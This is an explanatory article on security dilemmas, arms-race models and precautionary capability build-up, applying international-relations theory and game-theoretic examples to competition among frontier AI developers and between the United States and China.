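# Arms-race dynamics and precautionary capability build-up in frontier AI development

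## What a security dilemma is and who faces one in frontier AI

A security dilemma arises when steps one party takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. The idea comes from international relations, where it helps explain how two states that both want peace can end up arming against each other. Since at least 2018, policy writers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where the parties are governments and the companies that build the most capable systems. A common fear is that a rival will pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

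Much of the capability built in response to such fears is insurance. A remote contingency is an event that a party judges unlikely but grave enough to prepare for. A hedge is any measure that limits the loss if the event occurs. A precautionary build-up is the building of capability as insurance against a remote contingency, without a plan to attack or dominate. If the party maintains that capability permanently, at continuing cost, it has a standing preparation. A standing preparation such as a navy may alarm other parties, though a fire brigade does not.

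### Anarchy and the dilemma

In international relations, "anarchy" means only that no authority above states can enforce their promises to one another. The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named the security dilemma and traced it to anarchy. Groups that live side by side without a common authority must worry about attack, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours insecure, and when the neighbours prepare for the worst, the first group feels threatened in turn. Herz wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders", so the idea covered more than states from the start.

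The standard treatment of the security dilemma is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis starts by noting that a householder can put bars on the windows and worry no one except burglars, whereas states can seldom protect themselves without worrying other states. Between the wars, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. And even a state with good intentions today cannot bind its future leaders.

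Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum that shows how one side reasoned about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, be much worse off if Russia alone built, and have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off" if both did. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the fourth possibility, that neither side should build.

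Leaders who do not see the dilemma make it worse. They assume that everyone knows their arms are for protection, so they take an objection as proof of bad intent. They also think that arming has no drawback except the expense, so when in doubt they buy more. Jervis also describes the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to provoke a Germany that might only be frightened, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A government that understands the security dilemma may still not know which kind of rival it has.

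### Two variables and four worlds

According to Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with a given technology. He asks whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and whether a state should strike first or wait, given the forces it already has. The first question matters for arms races. When defence is cheaper than attack, a state can restore its safety by spending less than its rival did, the rival's response is smaller again, and the build-up tapers off. The second matters in crises, because an advantage to striking first gives even a peaceful state a reason to attack.

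The other variable is distinguishability, which is how well an outsider can tell a threatening use of a capability from a harmless or defensive one. A fortress cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory, but tanks can be used to invade, and a defender may want them too. Delegates to the interwar disarmament talks spent much of their time on this problem. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought the distinction hopeless because it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that many cases are clear even if the line is blurred.

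Distinguishability differs from observability, which is how well an outsider can tell how much capability a party has. A spy may count every tank and still not know what the tanks are for. Jervis could mostly take observability for granted because he thought states could rarely disguise purchases of offensive weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so nobody can take observability for granted with AI.

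Putting the two variables together gives four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence** | World 1, "doubly dangerous". Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | World 2, a milder dilemma. Example: well-protected land-based nuclear missiles |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | World 3, no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that an enemy can hunt down | World 4, "doubly stable". Example: missile submarines that an enemy cannot find |

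In the first world, the forces that protect a state can also conquer its neighbours, and striking first gives an advantage. European leaders before 1914 believed that whichever army moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Jervis thinks the second world fits most of history. In his nuclear example of this world, each missile carries one warhead and sits in a strong shelter. The missiles could be used for attack or retaliation, but an attacker would use up more than one missile for each missile it destroyed, so each side can ignore all but drastic increases in the other's missile force.

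The third world is hypothetical, and Jervis thought it unlikely. Submarine-launched missiles serve mainly for retaliation and are not used to destroy other submarines, so the threatening purchase is anti-submarine equipment. A state can show good faith by not buying this equipment, but if it works well, a state that buys it can remove the other's protection. If the equipment doesn't work well, the result is the fourth world, in which each side can build as many submarines as it likes and the other need not respond.

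Europe before the First World War also belongs in this last world. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that the powers could have made themselves secure had they understood this. Instead, they acted on the belief that attack had the advantage. There is even more room for mistaken belief about AI. Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) was an early application of the concept to the United States and China. Meserole noted that nobody knew how armed forces would use AI or how powerful it would become, and thought either uncertainty was enough to worsen the dilemma.

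### Two games that look alike

Game theory can model the choice between restraint and racing as a stag hunt, a story Jervis borrows from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so he leaves only because he fears that someone else will.

This is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but races if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below are from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), with A's payoff first in each cell.

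| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 2 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
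|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If inspectors prove to A that B is holding back, A will hold back too in the trust dilemma, because doing so gives it 10 rather than 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, A will still race despite the same proof, because racing gives it 12 rather than 10. Reassurance can therefore solve the trust dilemma, but the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing, or repeating the game so that each side can punish the other later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same point about AI companies, arguing that whatever would fix a prisoner's dilemma would also fix a stag hunt, which is the easier problem. However, repetition may not be possible if the first party to win a race can prevent another round.

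Suppose that, in a trust dilemma, A believes B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so A should restrain itself if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification of an agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could work even if it were far from perfect.

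That conclusion depends heavily on the zero in the table. If A's payoff from restraint while the other side races is −100 instead of zero, the threshold rises to about 93 per cent. The game is still a trust dilemma, but A must now be nearly certain that the other side will hold back. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and his example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The two camps could have disagreed about what to do even if they agreed about Soviet intentions.

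Writers on AI disagree about which game the parties are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each side's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number representing the strength of the rivalry. More capability raises a side's security whatever its rival does, so racing is always the better choice in this model. The formula omits the danger of losing control of the AI because the paper treats defeat by a rival as the more immediate threat. Katzke and Futerman include both that danger and the danger of war, and arrive at a trust dilemma instead. The disagreement is mostly about what belongs in the payoffs, which cannot be settled mathematically.

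### The parties in late 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is a program that learns from very large amounts of data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the leading American developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China. They build data centres full of specialised chips to train and run their models. For at least a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues, developers have turned more data and computing power into steadily better performance, so a stock of chips is a rough sign of what its owner could do next. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already causes tension between the United States and China.

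The United States and China, both nuclear-armed, are the main states involved. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. How far the two states are really arming against each other is disputed. Much of the alarm depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much more the first party to reach a capability gains than the second. Some writers think the first state with superintelligence could dominate the world, while others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly.

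Companies fit the theory less well than governments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races among companies alone, races among companies with state backing, and races directly between states. The anarchy Herz described only partly applies to two American developers, because they have courts and a government above them, while an American and a Chinese developer have no such common authority.

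### One purchase, four descriptions

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's increases drive the other's. People often use the phrase for any hurried spending on AI, which confuses arms races with security dilemmas, precautionary build-ups and ordinary commercial competition. A security dilemma is a situation that parties can be in without racing. A precautionary build-up is defined by its motive. In ordinary commercial competition, firms invest to win customers, and the loser forfeits sales rather than its safety.

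Specialists use the term "arms race" more strictly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks real arms races. It also distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation, in which two sides buy the same things at the same time for their own reasons.

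Suppose a company buys twice the chips it now needs. If it expects its customers to double their use within a year, this is ordinary commerce. If it expects no such growth but fears that supplies from Taiwan might stop, or that a rival might make a sudden leap, the purchase is a precautionary build-up. A useful check is whether the company would still place the order if it knew demand would stay flat.

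Whether a company's chip purchase creates a security dilemma depends on its effect on others, whatever the company's motive. Chips bought to serve customers can also train a more powerful model, and if that model would be useful in war, a foreign government may have good reason to feel less safe. The purchase leads to an arms race only if a rival buys more chips in response and the first company then increases its own order because of the rival. If each would have bought the same amount regardless of the other, their parallel growth is not an arms race.

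An outsider can see an order for chips but has to guess its purpose. Jervis found that states have used two rules of thumb to judge such things. They are more alarmed by a railway or port with no commercial value, since its builder can only want it for military reasons. They are also alarmed by arms beyond what defence seems to require. In 1939, for example, Neville Chamberlain asked what Germany could want with further arms when its forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully. Spare chips look harmless by the first rule, because their owner can rent them out, but threatening by the second. A rival who fears being left behind will probably give more weight to the second.

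## How precaution on both sides becomes an arms race

A rival that sees a buyer's spare chips as a threat will probably order more of its own, and the buyer must then decide whether to respond. In models of arms races, such exchanges can become expensive for parties that would rather not compete, for three reasons. Each side may respond to the other almost automatically, each may mistake the other's caution for greed, or each may know exactly what the other wants and still have to keep spending more to deter it.

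### Action and reaction

In 1919 Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, produced one of the first mathematical models of an arms race. It has one equation for each side. If *x* is one side's stock of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

change in *x* = *k*·*y* − *a*·*x* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the side responds to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its own arms slows further building, and *g* is the building it does regardless of the rival. The rival's equation is the same with *x* and *y* swapped.

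If the two sides are equal, their stocks stop changing when each reaches *g*/(*a* − *k*). If *g* and *a* are both 1, a side that ignores its rival (*k* = 0) stops at 1. If *k* is 0.5, both sides stop at 2, and if *k* is 0.9, they stop at 10. The last figure is so high because each unit one side adds leads the other to add 0.9 of a unit, which leads the first to add another 0.81, and so on. If *k* is at least as large as *a*, both stocks grow without limit.

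Precautionary build-up counts towards *g*, even if the reason for it has nothing to do with the rival. Suppose one company wants one extra unit of computing power in case its supplies fail, while its rival has no such worry and a *g* of zero. If *k* is 0.9 for both companies, the first company's one-unit precaution leads them to buy ten units in total, about 5.3 for the first company and 4.7 for the second.

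An arms race is hard to recognise from totals alone. Under the same formula, two sides with *g* = 10 and *k* = 0 come to rest at 10 units each, the same as the pair with *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.9, but neither has responded to the other. To tell the cases apart, an observer would need to see what one side does when the other's plans change.

In a draft paper, *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that the states in Richardson's equation react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack. A government that could foresee its rival's response might decide not to build the first unit. The equation's states also hold no beliefs, so a feared enemy and a trusted neighbour with the same *k* provoke the same response. The equation has no budget limit either, although real states run out of money long before their arms become infinite. It is best used to show how strongly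 the total depends on *k*. It doesn't explain why *k* would be high, which depends on what each side believes.

### Spirals and deterrence

In the spiral model, states arm in response to each other because they are uncertain about each other's motives. Two states that want only to keep what they have go through the cycle Herz described. Each knows that it meant no harm and sees the other's response as unprovoked, so their suspicion grows along with their arms.

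In the deterrence model, one of the states is greedy. It wants its neighbour's territory or influence, and it takes restraint as a sign that the neighbour won't fight. The neighbour keeps the peace by arming, because concessions invite further demands. The spiral and deterrence models therefore imply opposite responses to a rival that is arming. The British leaders who tried not to provoke Germany in the 1930s were acting on the spiral model when the deterrence model applied.

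The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser have studied what a rational government could learn from a rival's behaviour. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it values conquest for its own sake and a "security seeker" if it does not. A build-up is evidence of greed only if greedy states are more likely than security seekers to build up.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy state would build 90 per cent of the time. If a security seeker would also build 90 per cent of the time, seeing the rival build should leave the estimate at 20 per cent. If a security seeker would build only 30 per cent of the time, seeing the rival build should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent, and seeing it hold back should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent.

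How often a state that seeks only security would build up its arms depends partly on whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. If the state could protect itself with weapons that are useless for attack, buying offensive weapons suggests that it has aggressive aims. If the same weapons serve both purposes, even a peaceful state has to buy them, so observers learn little about its intentions from the purchase.

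A state that fears its neighbour would arm whatever its motives, so its arms are weak evidence of what those motives are. But the neighbour may make the mistake Jervis described, of assuming that everyone knows it to be peaceful, and so attribute the arms to greed. A rational observer must therefore consider what the rival believes about the observer, as well as what the rival wants. Two sensible governments can still get into an arms spiral if neither knows how threatening it looks to the other.

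Kydd's answer is that states can reassure each other through costly signals. A peaceful state can make a concession that a greedy state would be unwilling to copy, such as giving up forces it would need for an attack. A small gesture doesn't work, because a greedy state would make it too. But a concession large enough to convince a rival may also leave the state exposed if the rival is greedy.

The size of an arsenal is also an unreliable guide to motives. In one version of Fearon's 2011 model, a greedy state faces a security seeker, and the security seeker arms more on average. It needs weapons to deter an attack, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it won't be able to use. Both states know which kind of rival they face in this version, so it does not describe how an observer learns a state's motives. But it does undermine the assumption that the more heavily armed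 state must be the greedier one.

Peace can also break down over doubts unrelated to greed. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack, and separates two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The pre-emptive motive is how much better off it would be fighting from the outset than being caught by surprise.

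If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither would gain from predation. More weapons then always help, because they make war worse for the attacker. But suppose that each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Neither can be sure that the other will choose peace, so being caught by surprise becomes a live worry. For two equal groups, peace now survives only if

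value of lasting peace − value of a surprise attack > value of fighting from the outset − value of being surprised

This condition applies even when the estimates are almost perfect. The numbers below are illustrative, with lasting peace worth 10 throughout.

| Weapons | Surprise attack | Fighting from the outset | Being surprised | Left side | Right side | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
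| Few | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| More | 7 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Devastating | −10 | −20 | −21 | 20 | 1 | Yes |

In the middle row, a group gains less by attacking a peaceful neighbour than it did with few weapons, so deterrence has improved. Peace still fails because being attacked by surprise has become much worse. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that nuclear weapons belong in the last row and that semi-automatic guns in African civil wars may belong in the middle one. They also find that unequal strength sometimes helps keep the peace, since the stronger group has little to fear and the weaker group has little to gain by striking first. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to make predation unattractive.

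Their model takes the stocks of weapons as given, so it cannot explain why the groups bought them. It does show that two sides can buy weapons to deter each other, succeed, and end up in more danger than before.

### Arming when motives are known

Fearon's 2011 model suggests that perfect information about motives would not end arms races. In the model, two identical states know each other's preferences. In each period, they decide whether to build one unit of arms, see what the other has built, and then decide whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, so a higher *m* favours defence.

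If conquest is valuable enough and building is cheap enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Fearon calls such a move a "break out". If an attacker needs *m* times the defender's arms to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). That is one unit when *m* is 3, two when it is 2, and three when it is 1.5. As *m* approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit, and at exactly 1 the states never stop building.

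On this path neither state attacks or gets ahead, but both pay for every unit. They also build more if a breakout is harder to detect. At *m* = 1.5, for example, the stopping point would rise from three units to five if a state could add two units before its rival noticed. Monitoring a rival's stockpile can therefore save money even when its motives are known. In a version of the model where more arms improve the odds of winning without guaranteeing victory, the states may fight at the start because the build-up would cost more than it is worth.

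*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) describes a further feedback loop, in which each state's arms spending leads the other to spend more. Arms deter a rival, but a state must keep paying for them as long as peace lasts, and it can't spend that money on anything else. Peace therefore becomes less attractive to the arming state, which is more tempted to gamble on a war that would remove both the rival and the expense. The rival then needs more arms to deter it. This extra spending makes peace less attractive to the rival too, so the first state needs more arms in turn.

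What limits cooperation in this model is the "war constraint": for each state, armed peace must be worth at least as much as the best attack it could launch. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, build on Fearon's model and write the constraint in a form that can be put in the following notation:

(1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ the highest available value of 1 − *s* + *p*·*w* / (1 − *δ*)

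Each state has an income of 1 per period. The left side is the value of peace, in which a state spends *a* on arms and gets half of some disputed issues worth *v*. The right side is the value of an attack, in which it spends *s* on arms for one period and wins with probability *p*. The winner receives *w* in each later period, after the costs of war, and the loser gets nothing. A state weights the next period by *δ* relative to this one.

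In this example, *δ* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.2. Ruling the rival's territory is worth 0.5 per period, and the war reduces the winner's payoff by 0.2 per period. The prize *w* is then 1.35. An attacker needs 2.5 times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. The table expresses the values of peace and of the best attack as steady incomes per period.

| Share of income each state spends on arms | Peace | Best attack | Does peace hold? |
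|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.45 | No |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.08 | No |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Just |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | Just |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.54 | No |

Below 20 per cent, the states are too weak to deter each other. Above 50 per cent, they are well defended, but peace is so expensive that each would rather fight a war and risk losing.

The feedback accounts for more than half of the 20 per cent. If A spent nothing on arms in peacetime, B could deter it by spending about 9 per cent of its income. But that spending makes peace less attractive to B, so A must spend about 14 per cent to deter B. B then needs about 16 per cent to deter A, and the figures keep rising in ever smaller steps until both reach 20 per cent.

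States in this model also want arms because the better-armed side gets more of what it wants in disputes, even without a war. An agreement can stop them from competing for that advantage, but in the example it cannot take spending below 20 per cent, because at any lower level one of them would attack. A treaty that aimed for zero would fail even if both governments signed it in good faith and inspectors confirmed that they were complying.

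Fearon contrasts this with the standard security dilemma, in which the problem arises because states that are content with the status quo are unsure whether others want their territory. In his model, the waste comes from the burden of deterrence and can arise even when states know each other's motives. Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, but it would not remove this burden. Measures that make attack harder, war more costly or victory less valuable would help.

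But the model does not quite describe parties who want only to be safe, because the feedback occurs only if there is a prize for winning, even if neither side plans to seize it. If ruling the rival's territory were worth nothing in the example, the states could live in peace without arms, because even the winner of a war would lose more than it gained. For AI, the equivalent prize would be a large advantage for the winner, and whether there is one is still disputed.

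### When a stronger offence makes things better

In the example, a shift towards offence at first does only harm. If an attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, each state can keep the peace by spending about 8 per cent of its income. If the attacker needs two and a half times the defender's arms, each state must spend 20 per cent. If it needs only twice the defender's arms, no level of spending keeps the peace, and the states fight.

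Bressler and colleagues find that if the advantage of offence keeps growing after that point, welfare, meaning the combined value of the outcome to both states, can start to rise again. Plotted against offensive advantage, welfare forms a U shape. It is highest when defence is strong and lowest in the middle, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long. When offence is very strong, war is likely, but the states commit fewer resources to it and it ends sooner.

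When offence is far ahead of defence, states put less into a war because extra arms don't make much difference and the outcome depends more on who attacks. A slightly larger army can tip the balance when attack and defence are evenly matched. Wars also end sooner when offence is far ahead, because an attack is less likely to stall. Once one state has eliminated the other, the survivor no longer needs to arm against it. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where more than a century of fighting between warlords ended around 1600, after new weapons and military organisation made it possible to conquer and hold large territories.

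The result holds only if war is not so destructive that even certain victory would be worse than peace. Offence must also already have the advantage, because welfare keeps falling until it does, and the war must eliminate one side. The military savings appear only if states care enough about the present to spend less than their whole income on arms. By the paper's formula, when attack and defence are evenly matched, that happens only if the total prize of war is worth less than four periods' income. In the example above it is worth 13.5, so both states would spend everything they had on arms.

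There are other reasons to treat the paper with care. Its measure of welfare adds the two states' welfare together, so it can rise even though one of them has ceased to exist. Bressler and colleagues themselves warn that leaders have often overestimated offence, and list wars that the attackers expected to win quickly, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. They add that forming a federation would bring the same savings without a war. The paper first appeared in 2021, and the 2024 version had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted.

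For the United States and China, the condition about destruction probably rules out the result. Bressler and colleagues note that nuclear weapons can make victory worse than peace if both sides could still retaliate after an attack. A technology that greatly favoured offence would improve matters only if it also removed the danger of retaliation, and a state that expected its rival to acquire such a technology would have a strong reason to act first.

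All these models treat the offence-defence balance as fixed while the states build. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can shift as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favours offence at first and defence later. They suggest this matters for AI because some of its uses scale up what people can already do. If they are right, a build-up that starts from a low level could make both sides less safe for some time before further investment began to protect them. Neither side would know in advance how long that would take.

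## When preparing for an unlikely threat is worth its cost

A build-up that leaves both sides less safe for a time may still be worthwhile if it guards against something terrible. Philosophers and defence analysts have long argued over whether countries should keep armies for wars that will probably never come, and most of their arguments apply to any standing preparation. Nearly all of them accept that some preparation is sensible, but they disagree about how likely a threat must be to justify preparing, how much the preparation would help, and how much harm it does in the meantime.

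### The duty to be ready

Just war theory, the branch of ethics that asks when war is permissible, has mostly dealt with the decision to fight and with conduct in battle. In *Is a Military Really Worth Having?*, Balint (2021) raises the earlier question of whether a country is justified in building forces at all. His essay introduces a symposium on a 2020 book by the philosopher Ned Dobos, who accepts that some wars are just but doubts that most countries should keep an army.

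In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre makes the case for keeping a standing military. She uses Chiara Cordelli's idea of a prospective duty, which is a duty to act now so that one can fulfil another duty later. Suppose a child is drowning and the only person on the shore cannot swim. He has no duty to rescue the child, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But if he could have foreseen a reasonably high chance of such an emergency, and could easily have learnt to swim, he did wrong by not learning.

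Fabre argues that a just war is often a rescue, whether of fellow citizens from an invader or of foreigners from massacre, and a state without an army cannot fight one. A state that can expect to need force for this purpose therefore has a prospective duty to prepare. The duty lapses if preparing would burden the state more than it can reasonably bear, and the state must not prepare if doing so would place unreasonable burdens on third parties. Fabre also puts the burden of proof on those who would abolish the army, just as a man on the shore who cannot save a drowning person has to explain why he never learnt to swim.

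Dobos replied in the same symposium that this duty holds only if the threat is likely, force would succeed, and force would not backfire. In *International ethics*, a short version on the website of his university, UNSW Canberra, he changes the swimming example accordingly. The man could instead spend the money for lessons on a portable rescue device, which would give the child a somewhat lower chance of survival. His attempt at rescue might also make things worse. Dobos thinks it is then no longer clear that the man must learn to swim.

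The premise about likelihood is the hardest for a precautionary build-up to satisfy. Fabre's principle requires "a reasonably high chance" that the emergency will arise, as in her example of a region with a recent history of civil war, where informants and satellite images show one faction preparing to attack another. An unlikely threat doesn't meet that requirement. Anyone who wants to justify preparing for one has to argue that the size of the loss makes up for its low probability, as it does with fire insurance, and the swimming example doesn't establish that.

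Dobos's book favours civilian-based defence, in which a population resists an invader through organised non-violence. Fabre grants that unarmed peacekeepers can shield civilians and bear witness, but she thinks it is too optimistic to expect them to cope alone in conflicts like those in Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan. She also grants that an occupier may eventually tire of a population that refuses to cooperate, but some of that population will have died by then.

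Dobos adds that military power is a positional good, meaning its value depends on how much of it others have. Everybody can learn to swim without making anyone else a worse swimmer, but when a state enlarges its army, its neighbour's army becomes less useful. If every state tried to fulfil a duty to be stronger than its likely attackers, none would succeed.

The longest part of the dispute is about whether armies backfire. Dobos's book lists several ways they do, and Fabre answers four of them.

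- A foreign power that cannot be sure of a state's intentions may attack before the state does. Fabre replies that this matters only if the army itself makes an attack more likely, and she suspects that the risk is low for stable Western democracies and for powerful authoritarian states.
- Armies sometimes seize power. Fabre thinks this should weigh heavily in countries prone to coups, but less in France or Spain, where civilian leaders have brought rebellious forces to heel.
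- Leaders overestimate their chances of victory and blame enemy civilians too readily, so they fight unjust wars. Fabre agrees, but says that a state without an army may wrong people by leaving them unprotected. If the two risks were equal she would choose abolition, because harming people is worse than failing to save them. However, an army might protect many more people than it wrongly harmed.
- Military training wears down soldiers' natural reluctance to kill. Fabre accepts that this rules out forcing unwilling recruits into combat units. For volunteers, she wants careful checks on consent and programmes to undo the damage afterwards.

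Most of these replies depend on the country, so they defend only some armies, which Dobos can accept. In the summary of his essay in the Carnegie Council's *Ethics & International Affairs Volume 35.3 (Fall 2021)*, he allows that a standing army might be worth having in some conceivable circumstances, but holds that most states today face nothing like them. He likens a standing army to an assault weapon kept at home "just in case". Its owner can describe an emergency in which it would save the family, but the family lives with the risk of an accident or misuse every day.

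### Worst cases and lead times

Friedman (2008) makes a similar complaint about defence budgets in *The Terrible 'Ifs'*. He argues that American defence policy follows a version of the precautionary principle, which calls for acting to prevent a possible harm even if the evidence is uncertain and prevention is expensive. He relies on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks the principle is incoherent because every precaution creates new risks. Removing asbestos from a wall, for example, can release fibres that were harmless where they were, and the money could have bought more safety elsewhere.

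Friedman's main example is the "one percent doctrine" that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, the United States was to treat a 1 percent chance that terrorists would get a weapon of mass destruction as a certainty. Friedman notes that a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 problem justifies at most $100 of insurance, while someone who treats the problem as certain would pay almost $10,000.

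Friedman's calculation is a little too strict, because it makes sense to pay more than the average loss to insure against ruin. A household that could not survive the loss of its home is right to insure it, even though the insurer makes a profit. The risk of ruin can justify paying several times the average loss, but hardly a hundred times. Friedman agrees that uncertain dangers with grave and irreversible consequences deserve extensive effort. He objects to leaving the probability and the price out of the discussion.

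Friedman blames politics more than bad analysis. Armed services, contractors and members of Congress all gain from a sense of threat, and almost nobody gains from arguing that the country is safe. Most of these people believe what they say, but their jobs lead them to study one danger rather than compare it with others. The bias can also make a government underrate a threat. Friedman suggests that Washington neglected terrorism in the 1990s because no large agency existed to fight it.

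In *Embracing threatlessness*, Mueller goes through the threats one by one, borrowing the phrase "worst case fantasies" from the strategist Bernard Brodie. He notes that Japan's economic rise prompted the 1991 book *The Coming War with Japan*, and he sees the same reasoning in later alarm about China. He also counts the temptation to use an army as one of the costs of having one. He says the United States could not have gone into Vietnam or Iraq without an army in 1965 or 2003.

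Critics who call a threat remote can be wrong as well. Friedman wrote that North Korea's nuclear programme was due to shut down, but the country now has nuclear weapons. Mueller described Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 as the only time since the Second World War that one member of the United Nations had invaded another to absorb it. Russia has since annexed Crimea and claimed four more regions of Ukraine.

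Mueller's most useful argument is that a country doesn't need a large standing force against an invasion like Iraq's, because it could build one while it tried sanctions and diplomacy. The best reply is that some capabilities take years to build, so a country that waits for the threat to appear won't have them in time. Fabre's argument for a standing army rests on the same point, since a state that starts recruiting on the day of a massacre will be too late to stop it. The Gulf War is also weak evidence for Mueller, because the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait with forces it had already built for the Cold War.

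A country can safely wait to prepare for a threat if it will have enough warning to prepare in time. With a year's warning, it can put off making ammunition that takes six months to produce, but it must already have officers who take ten years to train. Mueller would keep small rapid-response forces, a few nuclear weapons and the ability to rebuild. So he and his critics can both support keeping the capabilities that take longest to replace, and their dispute is about how many those are.

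### A test with numbers

A simple formula combines these arguments. Suppose a threat has probability *p* of occurring each year and would cause a loss *L*. Preparation costs *c* per year and averts a share *r* of that loss, but it also alarms rivals, whose reactions add *q* to the probability.

Without preparation, the expected loss is *p*·*L*. With preparation, the threat has probability *p* + *q*, the remaining loss is (1 − *r*)·*L*, and there is *c* to pay. Preparation therefore pays if

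*r*·*p*·*L* − *q*·(1 − *r*)·*L* > *c*

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real threat. The probability *p* is 1 per cent, *L* is 1,000, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 2. The expected loss without preparation is therefore 10.

| Rise in probability from rivals' reactions (*q*) | Expected loss with preparation | Cost of preparation | Total | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
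| None | 5.0 | 2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 percentage points | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 percentage points | 8.0 | 2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 percentage point | 10.0 | 2 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

Preparation is well worth doing if rivals ignore it, but it stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.6 percentage points. If *q* reaches one percentage point, preparation no longer reduces the expected loss, so it would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

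Fabre and Dobos disagree about *q*, specifically whether an army deters attack, which would make *q* negative, or invites it. If *q* is −0.2 percentage points, the total in the example falls to 6. The one percent doctrine replaces *p* with certainty, which raises the most anyone should pay from 5 to 500, even if rivals do not react.

The break-even point depends heavily on how well the preparation works. If it averts 80 per cent of the loss instead of half, *q* can rise to 3 percentage points before preparation stops being worthwhile, because the same protection also covers the extra danger. If it averts only 30 per cent, the limit is about 0.14 points. Weak preparation is therefore much worse than strong preparation that alarms rivals just as much.

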